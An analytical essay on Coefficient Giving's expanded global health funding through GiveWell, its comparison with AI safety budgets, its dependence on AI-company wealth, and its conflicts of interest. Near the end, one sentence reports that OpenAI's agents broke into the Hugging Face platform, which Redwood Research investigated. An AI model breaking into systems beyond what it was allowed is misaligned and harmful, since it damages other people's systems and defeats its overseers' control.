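Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, more than in 2015. GiveWell's expansion will start with the Malaria Impact Accelerator, a partnership with the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, the largest international funder of malaria programmes. The Global Fund approved the accelerator at a board meeting in late October (Global Fund, 2026). The accelerator will fund only malaria programmes that meet GiveWell's standard for funding, in a smaller group of badly affected countries than the Global Fund usually supports.

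GiveWell will share decisions about these programmes with its partners. The first grants, worth nearly $55 million, will expand work that the countries have already prioritised, and the Global Fund (2026) expects its board to approve them in mid-December. GiveWell can also spend the malaria money outside the partnership. It aims to make at least $2.5 billion in new malaria grants from 2027 through 2032, and Coefficient Giving's commitment would cover 80% of that minimum.

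### Berger and Reid on GiveWell's extra value

Berger and Reid agree on funding GiveWell but disagree about one of the reasons. Berger thinks GiveWell's grants have some value beyond their cost-effectiveness scores. They are mostly safer and better evidenced than GHW's own policy and research grants, so he thinks funding both kinds adds a little worldview diversification. Reid thinks the comparison of bars already captures these benefits, so they give no further reason to fund GiveWell.

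Reid's position avoids counting the same advantage twice, and the higher fudge factor already gives GiveWell some credit for its stricter scoring. But in the 2025 comparison, two experienced teams differed threefold about the same grants, which gives Berger a reason to be cautious about a funder relying too heavily on its own scores. The disagreement has had little practical effect so far, since Berger calls the extra value modest and both men supported the increase.

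### New funds outside GiveWell

GHW is also expanding its grantmaking outside GiveWell's recommendations. The Health Aid Transition Fund will recommend at least $130 million in grants over three years, with money from Good Ventures, the Livelihood Impact Fund and a private donor. It will help governments choose which health services to keep, get more of the health budget to clinics and poor people, and raise more money for health within their own countries. Coefficient Giving had already made roughly $18 million in related grants. The fund will mostly pay for expert advice, but it can pay for services directly where that would release government aid that might otherwise go unspent.

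Launchpad Funds are meant to create more places for large donors to give. Each will have a general manager responsible for solving a particular problem, with the authority and budget to do it. Applicants can request $200,000 to $10 million to develop an idea for up to two years, or $10 million to $50 million or more to run a fund for up to three years. Coefficient Giving will favour funds that could later absorb at least $100 million from other donors.

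### Reliance on one evaluator

Some critics worry that too much money now follows GiveWell's research. Lewars (2026), in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, argued that donors should look more widely now that GiveWell's best options attract nine-figure grants. He added that because GiveWell has lowered its threshold, donors give up more by following its recommendations alone. He acknowledged that he stands to gain if donors agree, because he runs an advisory firm and manages a fund.

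More generally, GiveWell could be systematically wrong. If its methods undervalue some kind of programme, $4.5 billion will go to other programmes, and charities may design their work to suit one evaluator. Reid and his colleagues cannot rule out such an error, because they do not know whose estimates were more accurate in the 2025 comparison.

Coefficient Giving shares part of the concern. It wants the field to depend less on any single funder, itself included, so that charities can survive if one funder changes course and donors are less prone to groupthink. It hopes that Launchpad Funds will bring in more independent judgement. GiveWell has started to publish detailed reviews of what past grants achieved, and has promised to tell donors if it reaches a point where it has so much funding that it thinks they have better options.

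These replies are reasonable, but they do not yet match the scale of the problem. Additional donors would not diversify the research if they also followed GiveWell, and even a $50 million Launchpad grant is about 1% of what Coefficient Giving has committed to GiveWell's recommendations. GiveWell's reviews can identify programmes that did worse than it predicted, but they are less likely to identify good programmes it never funded.

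## How the budget compares with AI giving and depends on AI

In 2025 GHW approved somewhat more in grants than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety. Both have grown quickly since. For 2026 Coefficient Giving set aside $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations and planned to commit more than $1 billion to AI. It is spending faster because it expects large gifts from people who own shares in AI companies, so GHW's growth also depends partly on AI.

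### What the published figures show

Coefficient Giving's total giving rose by over 50% in 2025, to more than $1 billion. GHW approved over $400 million in grants that year, including grants for farm animals, according to Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026). Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the whole organisation was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving has published two sets of figures for AI. Berger's cover only technical AI safety, which is research on making AI systems safe. Oehlsen's, published in September 2026, also include security and "fieldbuilding", which means helping more people and organisations to work on the problem.

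| What the figure counts | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole organisation, money directed | – | over $1 billion | on track for $2 billion |
| GHW, grants approved | – | over $400 million | – |
| GHW, money set aside for GiveWell's recommendations | – | – | $1 billion |
| Technical AI safety, money given | $46 million | $157 million | – |
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, commitments | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
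| Biosecurity, grantmaking | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |

Subtracting GHW's $400 million from the 2025 total leaves about $600 million, but this is not the AI budget. Oehlsen's AI and biosecurity figures account for $416 million of it. The other $184 million or so could include AI policy grants, since Oehlsen's description of her AI total does not mention policy. Some of it could also come from rounding, or from staff counting grants at different points, since they may approve or commit money in one year and pay it in the next. It is also unclear whether GHW's $400 million includes the grants that GiveWell recommended, because the review that gives the figure describes the work of eight funds but none of those grants.

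The 2026 figures are even harder to reconcile. The GiveWell allocation, the planned AI commitments and the biosecurity grants together exceed $2 billion, before any money for farm animals, lead or vaccine research. Smith's $2 billion therefore probably covers something narrower, such as grants actually made, which lag well behind the GiveWell commitment.

The AI figures can at least be compared with each other. Oehlsen's total doubled in 2025 and should almost triple in 2026. In August 2026, the organisation committed $352 million to this work, slightly more than in all of 2025. A recent $160 million grant for a new research organisation called Resolution is larger than the 2025 total for technical AI safety.

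GHW's growth is harder to measure without a matching total for 2024 or 2026, but the GiveWell commitments, which rise again in 2027, suggest that GHW is also growing very fast. Its budget could be clearly larger than AI giving in 2027 unless AI commitments keep rising steeply.

### How Coefficient Giving divides the money

Berger described the traditional aim as equalizing marginal returns "within and sometimes across cause areas". GHW tries to match its funding bar to GiveWell's for the same reason. Within GHW, the bar makes it possible to equalize returns at least roughly.

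Comparing GHW with AI safety is much harder. An AI safety grant mostly buys a small reduction in the chance of a disaster, and the value of that reduction depends on how likely the disaster is and how much future generations count. Oehlsen's team also has a bar, but she did not say how it compares with GHW's 1,000x. Worldview diversification lets the organisation fund both without settling that comparison, but it does not determine how much each should get.

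Donors' preferences also affect the budget. GiveWell reported that on 8 December 2025 Coefficient Giving's board approved the original 2026 allocation for GiveWell's recommendations. Tuna and Moskovitz hold half the seats on the Board of Managers. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving wrote that it had deferred more to Good Ventures' wish to spend faster because it expected more money in future. Other donors can choose individual funds, so their preferences affect the totals too.

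Neither Berger's letter nor the 2026 announcements give a target share for either portfolio, a formula for setting one, or the total that Good Ventures plans to spend. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the split comes from staff's reasoning and how much from the main donors' wishes.

### Whether the portfolios compete

Berger acknowledged in March 2026 that the organisation still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds", and he also wrote that nearly every fund had a higher budget that year. Both can be true because, even when the total budget grows, giving more of it to one fund leaves less for the others. The growth shows that the AI expansion has not required general cuts to GHW, but not how much GHW would have received without that expansion.

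Competition for money is probably weaker in the short run than it looks from the totals, because the AI team lacks staff more than it lacks money. Oehlsen called staff time the main limit on the team's impact. The GiveWell money needs few of Coefficient Giving's own staff, so moving it to AI would not have let Oehlsen's team spend it well immediately. Berger had warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because some grantmakers might focus on helping to start organisations that could absorb more money later.

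That limit is loosening. Most of the GCR grants over $20 million that the organisation has ever made date from 2026. A typical grant on Oehlsen's side now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and her team took just 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. As it becomes easier to spend large sums on AI, the two portfolios will compete more directly for Good Ventures' limited money.

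### Money expected from AI companies

Much of the extra money that Coefficient Giving expects for global health depends on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets". Its July announcement did not name these assets, but there is good evidence that AI shares are a large part of them. Berger predicted in his letter that the AI boom would bring a surge of philanthropy. When Reid announced the $3.5 billion in November, he expected more giving from Good Ventures and "other funders", and he linked "other funders" to an essay about the fortunes that AI would create, by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe.

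Ransohoff estimated that stock market listings by the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI would produce about $370 billion in new charitable assets. If the owners gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion. Berger told Smith that a sum of this size would equal four or five Gates Foundations, but would be less than 10% of all US philanthropy. He said he had "basically no idea" how much would reach Coefficient Giving, because Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals.

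Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the listing price. Most of the promised money is not yet available, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

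Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, about $75 billion at the listing price, into a Public Benefit Fund. That money may do little for global health. Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the company would own the fund outright and had mentioned AI's effects on jobs as one possible use. The OpenAI Foundation, which owned 26% of OpenAI in October, works on some of the same causes as Coefficient Giving. It has hired Jacob Trefethen, who used to run Coefficient Giving's science programmes, to lead work on using AI against disease. The foundation's money could reach GHW's causes without passing through Coefficient Giving.

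The founders' promises show how uncertain Coefficient Giving's expected funding is, because modest errors in each assumption multiply into a very large error in the total. If the founders gave away 10% of their $112 billion each year and 10% of that went to GHW's causes, those causes would receive about $1.1 billion a year, slightly more than the 2026 allocation for GiveWell's recommendations. Both percentages are hypothetical. If the founders' shares lost half their value and only 5% of their giving went to these causes, the total would be $280 million a year.

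Good Ventures' exposure to AI is less clear. Anthropic named Moskovitz among the investors in its first large funding round in 2021, but Coefficient Giving's announcements about faster spending do not state the size or value of any Anthropic holding. Reid announced the $3.5 billion eleven days after Anthropic's listing but did not mention the listing.

### If AI makes later aid less necessary

Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did, could also reduce the value of waiting to spend. Coefficient Giving wrote in July that such AI, "if navigated safely", could make the world massively richer and reduce the need for global health and development giving. The more likely transformative AI is, and the earlier it is expected, the more reason there is to spend a fixed amount of GHW money sooner.

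This follows from GHW's own unit of value, by which an extra dollar does a tenth as much good for someone whose income has risen from $500 to $5,000 a year. To take an invented figure, suppose there is an even chance of such a rise within ten years. A dollar saved for those ten years would do on average 55% as much good as a dollar given today, before any investment return. To make waiting worthwhile, the saved money would have to grow by more than 82% over the decade, or a little over 6% a year. A foundation with large holdings in successful AI companies might earn that much, so high investment returns are a reason to wait even when transformative AI seems close.

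Berger and Reid expect transformative AI to arrive at different times. Coefficient Giving disclosed this in July without saying who expects it sooner, and added that the implications for GHW were "more nuanced" than simply hurrying. Berger and Reid could still agree on the $1 billion because the case for it did not depend mainly on AI timelines, and Reid left AI progress out of his reasons in November. Someone who expects transformative AI to take 30 years could support the same increase because they expect other donors to arrive soon.

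The argument also assumes that the new wealth would reach poor people. In an article that Coefficient Giving promoted in its newsletter, Rafael Latham-Proença argued that if AI speeds up growth in rich countries, poor countries could best catch up if their firms got help to acquire AI-enhanced capital. If poor countries need that kind of help to catch up, many people could still need bednets in a richer world.

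GHW has begun to fund work on this problem through its $10–30 million call for proposals, "Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI", which took applications until 21 August 2026. The money can pay for research, developing and carrying out policies, and building the field. Even $30 million is about 3% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding this year. A small sum is understandable for a new subject, but GHW's leaders already use predictions about AI to help decide how fast to spend a far larger budget.

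### If the expected money does not arrive

Coefficient Giving would rather act on today's information and "course-correct later" than let uncertainty stop it. A correction would probably mean a higher funding bar and less money for GiveWell's recommendations, as it did in 2023. It has warned that it could become "a far more substantial or far less substantial" funder of those recommendations.

A bednet that a family received in 2026 would still protect the children if AI shares later fell. But a charity that hires staff and enters new provinces because it expects larger grants in 2029 may have to dismiss people and close programmes if those grants don't arrive. A sharp rise and fall in funding could be worse for that charity than slower growth. Pollard reported that many nonprofits were not counting on an immediate windfall, and mentioned high borrowing costs and turmoil at the chipmaker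 Nvidia as sources of instability.

Other donors may not be able to fill the gap. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*, a critique on the EA Forum, argues that Coefficient Giving and GiveWell now depend on the same volatile source of money. The critic expected the grant to be outstanding, but thought it did not make the wider field less fragile. A fall in AI shares would reduce the fortunes of many donors at once, including those who were supposed to take over from Good Ventures.

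This dependence suits AI safety better than global health. If AI companies lose most of their value because progress has stalled, there may be less danger from AI to work on, but malaria will be no less common. If AI instead makes everyone rich, GHW's donors will have the most money when the people it helps need it least. These are reasons for GHW to spend some of the money before anyone knows how AI will turn out, and to recruit donors whose wealth comes from other industries.

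### Shares in AI companies and conflicts of interest

A funder that pays for AI policy work while owning shares in AI companies has a conflict of interest. It might avoid supporting rules that would lower the value of its shares, and others could reasonably suspect it of doing so even if it didn't. Coefficient Giving faces this problem because some important safety work happens inside for-profit companies, where it may invest instead of making a grant.

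On 22 October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced a new standard practice for its investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. It will immediately donate any shares it receives, or rights to future shares, to the Against Malaria Foundation, the bednet charity that received Coefficient Giving's largest grant. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says the aim is to keep the funder's AI policy work "credibly independent". The charity does not expect cash from the gift for some time and told supporters that it needs their donations as much as ever.

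The policy removes the most direct incentive. If an AI safety company that Coefficient Giving has backed becomes valuable, the profit will pay for bednets from the Against Malaria Foundation, and Coefficient Giving will keep no stake. An indirect incentive may remain, because Coefficient Giving already pays for many of the foundation's bednets. If the foundation made $50 million from donated shares, Coefficient Giving could cut its own grants by the same amount and spend the money elsewhere. But the foundation has said it could use $4–5 billion in new funding over six years, so there would be a good case for maintaining those grants. Coefficient Giving may also choose other recipients in future.

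According to Coefficient Giving's summary, the policy applies "going forward" to shares from the organisation's own impact investments. The charity's account adds that, by default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies Coefficient Giving funds. Neither description mentions shares that Good Ventures or its founders acquired earlier for other reasons, so the policy as described would not require them to give up any existing stake in Anthropic. To judge the remaining conflict, outsiders would need to know how large any such stake is, who controls it, and whether its proceeds must go to charity.

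The policy also doesn't cover donors who made their money at AI companies. Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of advanced AI increasingly depends on the market value of the companies being scrutinized. Stan's example was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and grantmakers recently recommended giving it more than $70 million over the next two years. If Anthropic employees became major donors to such work, they would help pay for investigations of their company's main competitor, and perhaps one day of their own company.

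Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient Giving is the "Anthropic Foundation". He told Smith that it lacks the personal stakes others have in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it tries to share notes with the OpenAI Foundation. His answer is more convincing about personal rivalry than about money. As more AI wealth flows through the organisation, its independence will depend partly on whether donors from AI companies can influence grants that affect those companies. This risk is much lower for bednet grants, which have almost no effect on AI companies' share prices.
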